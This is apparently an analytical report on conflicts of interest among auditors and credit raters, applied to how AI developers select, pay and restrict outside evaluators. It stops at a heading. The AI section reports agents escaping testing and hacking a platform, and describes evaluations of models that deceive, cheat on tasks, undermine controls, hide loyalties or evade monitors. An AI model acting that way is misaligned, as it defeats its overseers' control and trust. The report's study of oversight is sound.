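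Regulation can give investors another reason to want high grades. US insurance companies must hold more capital against riskier bonds, and regulators judge that risk partly by credit ratings, including those of Egan-Jones. Insurers therefore want bonds that pay the high interest of risky ones but have the ratings of safe ones. *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, Oxford Law Blogs, 2022) reports that among bonds rated by both Moody's and Egan-Jones, those with higher yields got better ratings from Egan-Jones. The difference was larger when a better rating could move a bond into a category that required less capital. An agency that honestly disagreed with Moody's would have no reason to disagree more near those boundaries, so this is good evidence that Egan-Jones was serving its customers.

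Egan-Jones' later troubles look more like those of an issuer-paid agency. The SEC (2022) found that sales considerations influenced Egan while he helped set a client's rating in 2019, and that in 2018 the firm kept rating a client that had supplied at least 10% of its revenue the year before. Egan-Jones paid a $1.7 million penalty and Egan paid $300,000, without admitting or denying the findings. By then, some of the firm's income seems to have come from the companies it rated. In August 2026 the SEC declined for now to let it register as a rater of asset-backed and government securities. Egan-Jones (2026) says the decision leaves its existing registrations intact.

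Investor-paid agencies can also lose income to readers who use their ratings without paying, as the old manuals did. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) models competition between investor-paid and issuer-paid agencies. It finds that investor-paid agencies produce more accurate ratings but can't dominate the market, partly because of this free-riding. In the model, they also make society slightly worse off, because two agencies do the same research. If that is right, regulators can't expect investors to replace issuers as payers without a subsidy or a law.

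### South Korea's assigned auditors

A South Korean reform that took effect in 2019 separated choosing the auditor from paying for the audit. A listed company may choose its own auditor for six years, and then a regulator picks one for the next three, but the company still pays the fee. Kim and Kim call this periodic auditor designation in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*

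The country had already required companies to change auditors every six years. According to Asia Business Daily's *Conflicts Arise Over Periodic Auditor Appointment System*, large frauds continued anyway, especially in shipbuilding and construction, and the government turned to designation as a last resort. When a company must change auditors but can choose the new one, firms that want the job still have a reason to please it.

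The regulator can also designate an auditor outside the six-year cycle on 27 other grounds, such as three straight years of operating losses or a planned stock market listing. Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reported that about half of all listed companies came under either form of designation. Periodic designation is more useful to researchers because it applies to a company when its turn comes, while the other grounds often single out companies already in trouble, which would make designated auditors look bad by comparison.

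Kim and Kim found that periodic designation was associated with better financial reporting. Their main measure was earnings smoothing, the practice of moving profit between years to make results look steadier than they are. The Korean study *주기적 감사인 지정기업과 자유수임 기업의 감사품질 및 지정기간 종료의 효과* compared changes at designated companies with changes at companies that still chose their auditors, and also found that audit quality improved significantly. It treats greater independence, higher fees and longer audits as joint causes of the improvement. That is a fair description of the reform, but the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from independence alone.

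Both studies infer quality from patterns in published accounts, because nobody can re-check a company's profit the way they can re-check a chimney's emissions. Korean companies dispute this inference. An evaluation of the reform had found a sharp fall in discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that neither cash flows nor a statistical model of normal accounting can explain, which researchers often read as a sign of manipulation. In Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform*, the companies reply that designated auditors may have accepted only the most conventional accounting treatments. A cautious auditor with no hope of keeping the client might well do that, and accounts can become more uniform without becoming more accurate. The companies have an interest in weakening the system, but they are right that the measure can't distinguish less manipulation from more conventional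 accounting.

Audits also became much more expensive. Asia Business Daily's *Sharp Increase in Audit Fees After Enforcement of the External Audit Act* reports that the average listed company's fee rose 82% between 2017 and 2020, and a survey by the companies' own association put the average at 125 million won in 2017 and 283 million in 2021. Designation probably contributed, since a company can't threaten to leave an auditor it did not pick. But the same reform set standard hours for audits and tightened rules on companies' internal controls, which would have raised fees even if every company had kept choosing its own auditor. If the higher fees bought more hours of work, they were also not entirely wasted.

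Companies lobbied to choose their own auditors for longer or to have them designated for a shorter period. In March 2023 the regulator said it had not decided between several options, although Asia Business Daily expected the six-and-three cycle to survive (*Periodic Auditor Appointment System '6+3' Remains Unchanged After Surgery*). By June 2026 audit fees were falling and the Financial Supervisory Service was worried about quality. An official quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Falling Audit Fees for Listed Companies* promised to expand designations for firms "with high audit quality". Firms would then earn assigned clients through good work, much as Gujarat's auditors earned more for accurate readings. But the regulator would need a reliable way to measure good work, and that was much easier to find in Gujarat.

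### Choice, payment and checking

The evidence implicates choice, including the power to dismiss, more than it implicates payment. The table sets out what changed in each case.

| | Who chose | Who paid | What else changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat factories | A lottery, instead of the factory | A central fund, instead of the factory | Higher fees, re-checks, accuracy pay | Far fewer false reports |
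| S&P from 1974 | Issuers gained influence | Issuers, instead of investors | Possibly better access to information | Higher ratings, perhaps more accurate |
| Arrival of Egan-Jones | Issuers could still choose S&P but could not stop a critic | Issuers still paid S&P | More scrutiny of S&P | More informative S&P ratings |
| Korean designation | The regulator, instead of the company | Still the company | Higher fees, longer audits | Better reporting on indirect measures |

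Korea is the most useful case for separating the effect of choosing the auditor from the effect of paying, because companies went on paying. If payment by the client were enough to corrupt an audit, designation should have achieved little. The arrival of Egan-Jones also improved S&P's ratings while issuers kept paying, and Qin and Zhou's results give little sign that accuracy depends on who pays. Griffin and Tang (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two teams inside a single rating agency, both supported by issuers' fees. The team that monitored existing CDO ratings judged them more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued them, which was the only one that had to win deals. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

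This is moderate evidence. The Korean measures are indirect, and the reform also raised fees and lengthened audits, so the extra hours may explain some of the improvement. Xia's result depends on when Egan-Jones chose to begin rating each company. The S&P case points somewhat the other way, because ratings rose after the payer changed, although issuers also gained the power to leave when they became customers. A company that picks its own auditor can also bargain the fee down until thorough work is unprofitable, as factories in Gujarat did. So payment still matters, but the amount and the conditions attached may matter more than who pays.

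The case for re-checking auditors' work is stronger than the case for changing only who chooses the auditor or only who pays. The only evidence on separate parts of the Gujarat reform concerns re-checks and the pay that depended on them. Taking away a company's choice of auditor removes a reason to report falsely but doesn't give the auditor a reason to look hard, and an assigned auditor whom nobody checks can still take a bribe or do as little work as possible.

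Whoever takes over choosing the auditor can have their own interests. The Gujarat researchers assigned auditors by lottery and had no stake in any factory. Egan-Jones was paid by subscribers who owned the bonds it rated, and it showed a similar leniency in the ratings that mattered most to them.

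## Did the reforms after Enron and 2008 work, including mandatory rotation?

The reforms after Enron took less power from companies than Gujarat's experiment or Korea's designation rule did. Under the U.S. Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a company still chooses and pays its auditor, but a committee of its directors makes the choice, and a new public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects the auditor's work. There is fairly good evidence that the inspections helped. The case for mandatory rotation, which limits how long an auditor may serve one client, is weaker, mainly because the client still picks the next auditor. After 2008, legislators and regulators did even less to change who chooses and pays the rating agencies.

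### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Most of the Act's rules on auditors respond to something that went wrong at Enron. The table lists the main rules and the effect each would probably have had there.

| Rule | Probable effect at Enron |
|---|---|
| An auditor may not sell an audit client any of eight kinds of service, including bookkeeping, valuation and internal auditing. The audit committee must approve most others in advance. | Andersen would have had to give up Enron's internal auditing and some of its other work. |
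| The audit committee hires, pays and oversees the auditor, and settles its disputes with managers. | Little, since Enron's committee was satisfied with Andersen. |
| The auditor must tell the committee which alternative accounting treatments it discussed with managers, and which it prefers. | Directors might have learned that the Raptor accounting was open to dispute. |
| The lead partner, and the partner who reviews the audit, must step down after five years. | Duncan, lead partner from 1997, could have stayed for the 2001 audit. |
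| A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officers worked on that audit in the previous year. | None for Andersen staff who took lesser jobs at Enron. |
| The PCAOB inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. | An inspector might have found Bass's objections in Andersen's files. |

Moving the choice of auditor from managers to directors helps only if the directors are willing to disagree with the managers. Audit committee members are barred from taking consulting fees from the company or having other ties to it, but they can still depend on its managers for information. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez (2020), in *Addressing the Auditor Independence Puzzle*, cite studies finding that audit committees often failed to monitor, largely because of the influence of company insiders. They propose putting more public investors on these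 committees and, in companies with a controlling shareholder, letting a majority of the other shareholders elect the auditor.

Congress was more careful to protect the independence of the inspector, the PCAOB. Listed companies fund it through a levy in proportion to their market value, and a company that dislikes a finding can't withhold its share. Fines pay for scholarships for accounting students, so the board gains no revenue by imposing them. However, the SEC approves the board's budget and rules and can review its penalties.

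The fines are small compared with a large client's fees. As passed in 2002, the Act capped them at $2 million per violation for a firm, or $15 million if the firm acted knowingly or recklessly, or was repeatedly negligent. The higher figure is less than a third of what Enron paid Andersen in 2000. Revoking a firm's registration is a far greater threat, because the firm could no longer audit public companies. But a regulator would be reluctant to do this to one of the four largest firms, because only three would remain. Those four audit companies that make up about 80% of the market's value, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post by George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for twelve years.

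### Did inspections improve audits?

Before 2002, accounting firms reviewed one another. The PCAOB's inspectors now examine a sample of audits every year at each firm with 100 or more listed clients, and at least every three years at smaller firms. Their most serious finding is that an auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the client's accounts may still have been correct.

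Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, tested whether investors trusted companies' profit figures more once inspections began. They measured how far a share price moved in the three days around a profit announcement, relative to the gap between the profit and analysts' forecasts. Investors who doubt a figure should react to it less, whether the news is good or bad. The reaction grew by almost 20% after inspections began, so a surprise that would have moved the share price by 2% before would move it by about 2.4% afterwards.

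Much else changed after Enron, so Gipper and colleagues relied on inspections reaching different companies at different times. They compared clients of the large US audit firms with foreign companies listed in the US, whose auditors the PCAOB did not inspect at first. Clients of small firms allowed a cleaner comparison. The board spread those firms' first inspections over three years, so companies whose auditors had been inspected could be compared with companies whose auditors were still waiting. Investors' reaction to profit news grew in both comparisons. The increase was not concentrated among Andersen's former clients, who had the most reason to reassure investors even without inspections.

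This is good evidence that investors found profit figures more credible, but weaker evidence that audits improved, since investors may have been reassured just by knowing that someone was inspecting the audits. Gipper and colleagues did not weigh the benefits against the costs. Two of the three had held research or advisory posts at the PCAOB, although the board did not fund the study.

More direct evidence comes from countries that don't let the PCAOB inspect their auditors, even when the auditors' clients are listed in the US. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared these auditors with foreign auditors the board could inspect. Auditors open to inspection more often reported serious weaknesses in their clients' internal controls, the safeguards a company uses to prevent errors and fraud. They also issued more going-concern opinions, which warn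 that a company may not stay in business, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections began, so the auditors closed to inspection were probably not worse to begin with.

Going-concern warnings may be a poor measure of audit quality, however. Aobdia, in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, had access to the PCAOB's findings on individual audits and found that audits with a going-concern warning were more likely to be deficient. Some auditors may use the warning as a disclaimer to protect themselves if the company fails. Lamoreaux's result doesn't rest on the warnings alone, though, because the other two measures support the same conclusion.

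Inspections also seem to change how auditors behave afterwards. DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that when inspectors reported more deficiencies in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm issued more adverse opinions on its clients' internal controls. These opinions were justified, because the clients who received them had errors in their accounts. Audit fees also rose, probably because the firms were doing more work.

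An auditor can fail investors by doing too little work or by hiding what it has found, and inspections appear to be better at catching the first. According to DeFond and Lennox, none of the deficiencies they studied showed that an auditor had missed or concealed a serious weakness known to exist. The auditors had either tested badly or misjudged how serious a weakness was. An auditor might well misjudge in a client's favour to please it, but an inspector who sees only the misjudgment can't tell why it happened. The evidence that inspections make auditors more diligent is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make them more independent.

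### Would rotation remove the conflict?

Congress required the partners in charge of an audit to rotate, but only ordered a study of whether companies should have to change audit firms. The two kinds of rotation affect different people's income.

Limiting a partner to five years with a client reduces what the partner would lose if the client left, but usually not to less than the partner's share of the expected cost of a scandal. In the earlier example, that share was only $20,000, while the partner would lose $300,000 a year if the client left. With four years left, that income is worth about $950,000 today, and with one year left it is still worth about $270,000. In the fifth year, the partner has no more income from that client to protect, but the firm may still reward a smooth handover. Partner rotation doesn't affect the firm's own income, because the firm keeps the client.

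Under partner rotation, the new partner can review the accounts without having to defend past decisions, but exposing a predecessor's mistake would damage the new partner's own firm. Duncan's predecessor on the Enron audit had become his boss in Houston, and rotating partners within a firm leaves that kind of relationship in place.

Firm rotation limits how much a firm can earn from one client. The firm in the earlier example earned $5 million a year above cost and faced an expected penalty of $20 million for hiding a problem. If the law let it serve the client for at most ten years, it would still do better by keeping quiet in each of the first four, because at least six years of income would lie ahead. From the fifth year, the remaining income would be worth less than $20 million after discounting, so it would do better by reporting the problem. With a twenty-year limit, it would do better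 by keeping quiet for the first fourteen years.

The departing firm also knows that a competitor with little reason to protect it will soon audit the same company. In the example, raising the chance of exposure from 5% to 8% was enough to make reporting the better choice. The prospect of exposure by a successor may be the best argument for firm rotation, since it could influence an auditor from the first year.

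In August 2011, the PCAOB asked for public comment on mandatory audit firm rotation (PCAOB 2011). Its chairman, James Doty, described rotation as a "counterweight" to the conflict created when clients pay their auditors (Doty 2011, *Issuance of a Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation*). The board asked whether to require rotation only for the largest companies, or only for audit relationships longer than ten years. It acknowledged opponents' concerns that changing firms is expensive and that audits may be worse in the early years, while the new firm learns the client's business.

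Companies, audit committees and accounting firms opposed the proposal. In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 for a bill to prohibit mandatory rotation, the Journal of Accountancy reported. Robert Hurt, a sponsor of the bill, told the House that rotation would have "serious negative consequences" for businesses, investors and consumers (Congressional Record 2013). The bill would also have stopped the PCAOB from requiring companies to use specific auditors, which would have ruled out Korean-style designation. The Senate had not voted on the bill by February 2014, when Doty told the SEC that the board was no longer pursuing rotation, according to WilmerHale's *PCAOB Ends Mandatory Rotation Project*. The proposal never got beyond the request for comments, CFO noted, so the US abandoned rotation without testing it.

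One practical objection to mandatory rotation is hard to dismiss, even though the opponents who raised it had an interest in the outcome. *PCAOB chair says board won't push on audit rotation*, from the New York State Society of CPAs, warned that companies may struggle to find a suitable replacement auditor. The ban on selling other services to audit clients makes this harder. A multinational that is audited by one of the four largest firms and buys valuations and systems design from two others has only one large firm left that could take over without first giving up other work. Rotation could also strengthen the large firms if companies forced to leave one nearly always moved to another.

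The European Union went ahead with mandatory rotation, and in December 2013 representatives of its member states approved a ten-year limit on how long an audit firm can serve a listed company, bank or insurer. WilmerHale notes that they allowed longer periods for companies that put the audit out to tender or hire two firms to audit jointly. These extensions weaken the effect of rotation on the auditor's income, as the twenty-year example shows. A tender does invite competitors to look at the company, but the company still chooses the winner.

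Italy required audit firms to rotate long before the EU did, while Spain passed a similar rule and then abandoned it. Italy's rule did not prevent the Parmalat scandal of 2003, in which auditors failed to uncover huge transfers between the company and the family that controlled it, according to Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez. One scandal is weak evidence against a rule, because nobody knows how many others it prevented. But rotation also failed to stop routine false reports in Gujarat, where a firm could audit the same factory for only three years in a row.

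The factories in Gujarat chose the next auditor, and each candidate wanted a job that could last three years. Under a term limit, the client can also still dismiss an auditor early, so the auditor still risks losing future fees.

Rotation could even make opinion shopping easier. Investors are normally suspicious when a company changes auditors, but if the law forces every company to change, a company can look for a more lenient auditor without standing out. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez argue that neither rotation nor bans on auditors providing other services solves the problem of auditor independence. Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation would work better if someone other than the client chose the new auditor.

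### Reforms of the rating agencies

US reforms of credit ratings did little to limit issuers' power to choose their rater. Congress acted in 2006 to increase the number of agencies, hoping that competition would improve ratings, but this also gave issuers more places to look for a generous rating. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) cites reporting that competition to supply inflated ratings has since increased, as Becker and Milbourn's study of Fitch would lead one to expect.

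After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 opened the way to a more direct remedy, a board that would assign agencies to rate new structured securities, such as those backed by mortgages. The SEC published a study of the idea in 2012 but did not adopt it. Some critics of issuer-pays have proposed a version that assigns agencies at random and pays them directly from the proceeds of the sale. The issuer would still bear the cost, but it could not choose the agency or threaten to switch to another.

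The EU introduced narrower rules that require two ratings for structured securities. They also limit how long an issuer may keep the same agency for some securities that, like CDOs, are built out of other securities. A second rating makes it harder for an issuer to rely on a single lenient agency. But most CDOs already had ratings from at least two agencies before 2008, and the two usually agreed, so requiring two ratings would probably not have prevented the failures on its own.

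Lucas thinks all reforms of this kind address the wrong problem, because an agency that no longer has a reason to inflate its ratings may still not know how to produce accurate ones. He uses the collapse of the mortgage market as a test. Sales of new subprime mortgage bonds fell from $509 billion in 2006 to almost nothing in 2008, so S&P had hardly any new deals to win by being lenient. If the fees had been the problem, its ratings of existing bonds should have become accurate.

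They did not. In April 2008, UBS analysts predicted that 292 of the 400 subprime bonds covered by a group of market indices would lose principal. S&P had downgraded many of these but still rated 96 investment grade (above junk), including 24 rated AAA. In July the UBS analysts named 257 bonds that they expected to lose everything, and S&P rated 39 of them investment grade. All 257 lost everything. Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked skill. Regulations that relied on ratings had guaranteed S&P customers for decades, so it could make money without being good at judging credit risk.

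This is a useful test, but it doesn't isolate skill as cleanly as Lucas suggests. S&P still rated other kinds of bonds for the banks that had arranged the mortgage deals, and may not have wanted to embarrass them. A sudden downgrade could force investors to sell, and would also have been an admission that the original grade was wrong, when investors were looking for someone to sue. The UBS predictions also come from research Lucas himself published at the time, though they proved correct. Griffin and Tang's comparison of two teams within one agency also suggests that some agency staff could have given CDOs more accurate grades than the ones published.

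The test covers only two years, so it can't show the long-run effects of assigning raters. If decades of easy fees had eroded S&P's skills, a short break from competing for mortgage deals would not restore them, but a permanent change in who chooses the agency might do so eventually. Lucas's evidence is a good reason not to expect quick results from assignment, but a weaker reason to think it would fail.

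Lucas would instead require agencies to balance their income from issuers with income from research sold to investors. This would work only if investors want accurate research, and those who can hold less capital against highly rated bonds may not. He therefore thinks it important that US regulators have stopped using ratings to set capital requirements for banks, and for insurers' mortgage-backed securities. As a result, fewer investors benefit from inflated grades, and this may be the most useful of the post-crisis changes. It did not cover insurers' other bonds, among which Egan-Jones gave better grades to those its customers wanted.

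### The state of the rules in 2026

The PCAOB's levy protects it from the companies whose auditors it inspects but not from the SEC, and that has become its main weakness. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce staff, according to Kramer.

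In August 2026 the PCAOB published inspection results for the four largest firms that were much better than in earlier years. The share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies was 26% in the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. Inspectors looked at 64 audits per firm, and Kramer puts the odds that chance explains Ernst & Young's latest improvement at about one in 6,000.

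The firms may have improved, since their results were getting better before the board changed. Inspectors might also have chosen easier audits or applied a looser standard. Or the firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings, since a firm can challenge a draft report before the public sees it. Kramer suspects the last of these. The board dated its reports on the four firms up to nine weeks apart, whereas a year earlier it had dated them all the same day. He rightly calls his suspicion speculative, because the law keeps almost everything about inspections confidential. Most of the current board members took office in 2026, after the year of the inspections, so a change in their attitude could have affected the final reports more easily than the inspectors' work.

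The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, all used to work at Ernst & Young, the firm with the largest improvement. Kramer asks whether they stepped aside from decisions about their former employer, but doesn't claim that any of them intervened. The public doesn't know the answer, so the board has a problem with independence in appearance even if all three behaved properly. An audit regulator needs people who understand auditing, and most people who do have worked for a large audit firm.

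In June, Cohn (2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*) reported that Logothetis plans to revise the inspection programme. The board has also proposed to drop parts of the quality-control rules it adopted in 2024, including a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Each firm would have chosen and paid its own evaluator, which is a version of the conflict this report examines. In November the board updated its agendas for new standards and rules after its first public consultation (Prickett 2026, *PCAOB publishes agendas for setting standards and rules following first public consultation*).

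The rules on auditors' independence may change too. In May 2026 Hohl said that the PCAOB should rescind its own independence rules and rely on the SEC's, which the SEC may also revise over the following year. He argued that the board's rules are unnecessary and that some conflict with more recent SEC rules. *Auditor independence*, in the newsletter The Dig, quotes his remarks from the Wall Street Journal and attacks them as deregulation for the benefit of the large firms. Its concern about tax advice is reasonable, because it is unclear whether the PCAOB would keep its 2005 ban on auditors providing tax services to public audit clients for fees that depend on the result. The SEC already eased its own independence rules in 2020.

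Hohl also says the rules must take account of accounting firms' partnerships with AI companies. According to The Dig, the largest firms are promoting audit software from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft while signing agreements to help sell those companies' products. A firm in such a partnership would have a commercial interest in the success of a company it might one day audit.

A separate SEC proposal from May 2026 would exempt many more companies from having an auditor check their internal controls. Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal* reports that about 81% of companies would qualify, though they make up only about 6.5% of the value of publicly traded shares. The exempt companies would still need an audit of their accounts, and Gipper and colleagues found that PCAOB inspections did even more for the credibility of companies that did not need the internal-control check. That result is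 reassuring about the exemption only if inspections remain as strict as the ones they studied.

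## How do AI developers choose, pay and restrict their evaluators today?

No public body inspects AI evaluators as the PCAOB inspects audit firms, and no law stops a developer's managers from choosing their own evaluator. For now the system depends on promises developers made in September 2026. In July, AI agents OpenAI was testing had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down and pledged to embed outside evaluators in his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators "employee-like access".

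On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the signatories pledged to monitor what their systems can do and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC (2026) pointed out that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would report to, so each developer has worked out its own terms with each evaluator.

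Until then, most outside evaluators had tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release, often in a hurry. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days to examine its Astra model, but gave it only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, so they can watch a model during training and talk to the people building it.

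### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator six days after Amodei's pledge. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, will test models and safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic describes this money, which is not the price of the audit, as building evaluation capacity, while the joint press release from Accenture describes it more broadly as investment in AI safety.

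Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but says that in the long run "funding should come from pooled or government sources". It says it is paying now because the work is urgent. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the deal is not exclusive, so Accenture may evaluate other developers and Anthropic may bring in other evaluators.

The fee is probably a small part of Accenture's conflict of interest. Accenture had revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or less than 0.3% of that revenue. But Enron's fees were also a small share of Andersen's income, and Andersen's Houston office still depended on them. Faculty may likewise depend on Anthropic much more than Accenture as a whole does.

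Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger concern. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group to help companies adopt its Claude models, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Accenture's evaluators found that Claude was unsafe, its consultants would have more trouble selling services built on it. This conflict would exist even if Anthropic never threatened anyone. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the potential conflict.

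Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley. A Reuters article carried by NDTV describes the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR reports about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

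Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Access | What the evaluator may see | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow (SecureBio, for example) | Material for one limited investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Broader | More internal information | Its findings without approval, apart from redactions that it can challenge in public |
| Employee-like (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | The same as for broader access |

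According to Reuters, all of Anthropic's evaluators except METR were at an early stage in October, with more limited access and publication rights. That would include Accenture, even though Anthropic pays it and had announced it as an embedded evaluator a month earlier. A company can restrict any evaluator's right to publish, but an evaluator is presumably less likely to object when that company is also its customer.

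METR had to bargain for its terms. Reuters had reported earlier the same week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks then said that Anthropic had become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. The timing may have helped METR get good terms, because Amodei had just singled it out in a widely read essay as a suitable evaluator, and a breakdown in the talks would have embarrassed him.

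Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include independence, meaning they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes closer to meeting these criteria than Accenture does, although METR works in Anthropic's offices and on its computers.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI has published its expectations of evaluators, which it calls assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas and seven principles, including time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay protects the public from ordinary security flaws, because attackers would otherwise learn of a flaw before OpenAI had fixed it. But if an assessor finds a secret loyalty in a model, the delay could give whoever planted it time to remove the evidence.

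OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines that post's description of them with Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and OpenAI passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | Question | Main terms |
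|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors, and would anyone notice? | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Transluce | Do OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks? | Six weeks from early December; no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results) produce misbehaviour that its monitors missed? | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a further study of the monitors has preliminary agreement |
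| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal about faults during training? | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings |

Transluce has published the most detailed account of its terms. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The team will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It will also see the models' raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. Transluce can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and will report its requests and any refusals.

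OpenAI can also request redactions from the report, and Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models, even if it finds that one is deceiving its users. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose role is roughly that of a listed company's audit committee. This is a safeguard if the committee is willing to act, but Enron's audit committee heard that the company's practices "push limits" and did nothing about them.

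The restrictions on Apollo mostly concern what it learns from people. It can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that someone had switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo could look for proof in the records it has permission to see, or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If Apollo found no proof and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited its conclusions, but not what the engineer had said. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether employees' claims against it are published. OpenAI isn't allowed to request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

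OpenAI also decides in advance which employees may talk freely to Apollo. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story, reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Those other employees would therefore be unable to discuss a problem with Apollo in private.

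Critics say these terms break Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access, that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the agreements may well satisfy the Accord, but not the "employee-level access" that Altman had pledged earlier. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. It also found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is "less expansive" than what METR proposed in October.

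OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to obtain statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors get "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

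The critics are right that the access falls short of what was promised, since Transluce itself says it is "not comparable" to an employee's. The lack of standards doesn't explain the shortfall, because Anthropic and METR agreed on broader terms a month earlier without any standards to work from. But these are pilots, and Transluce expects a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027. The terms of that follow-up will show whether OpenAI started small out of caution or means to keep the access narrow.

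The assessors accepted terms that at least one of them had recently called inadequate. Seven weeks before its agreement, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outsiders need access equivalent to an employee's, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Apollo may have reasonably decided that partial access was better than none. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that evaluators can only decide which terms they will tolerate.

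None of the four assignments, as OpenAI and the assessors describe them, includes checking whether a model secretly favours a particular person. Apollo's comes closest, since it will look for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. But if a senior executive had ordered that a model be loyal to someone, the model would be carrying out the intentions of at least one person in charge. METR sets its own priorities within the training run, so it could look for such a loyalty if the agreed access covers the right material.

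### Three dismissals

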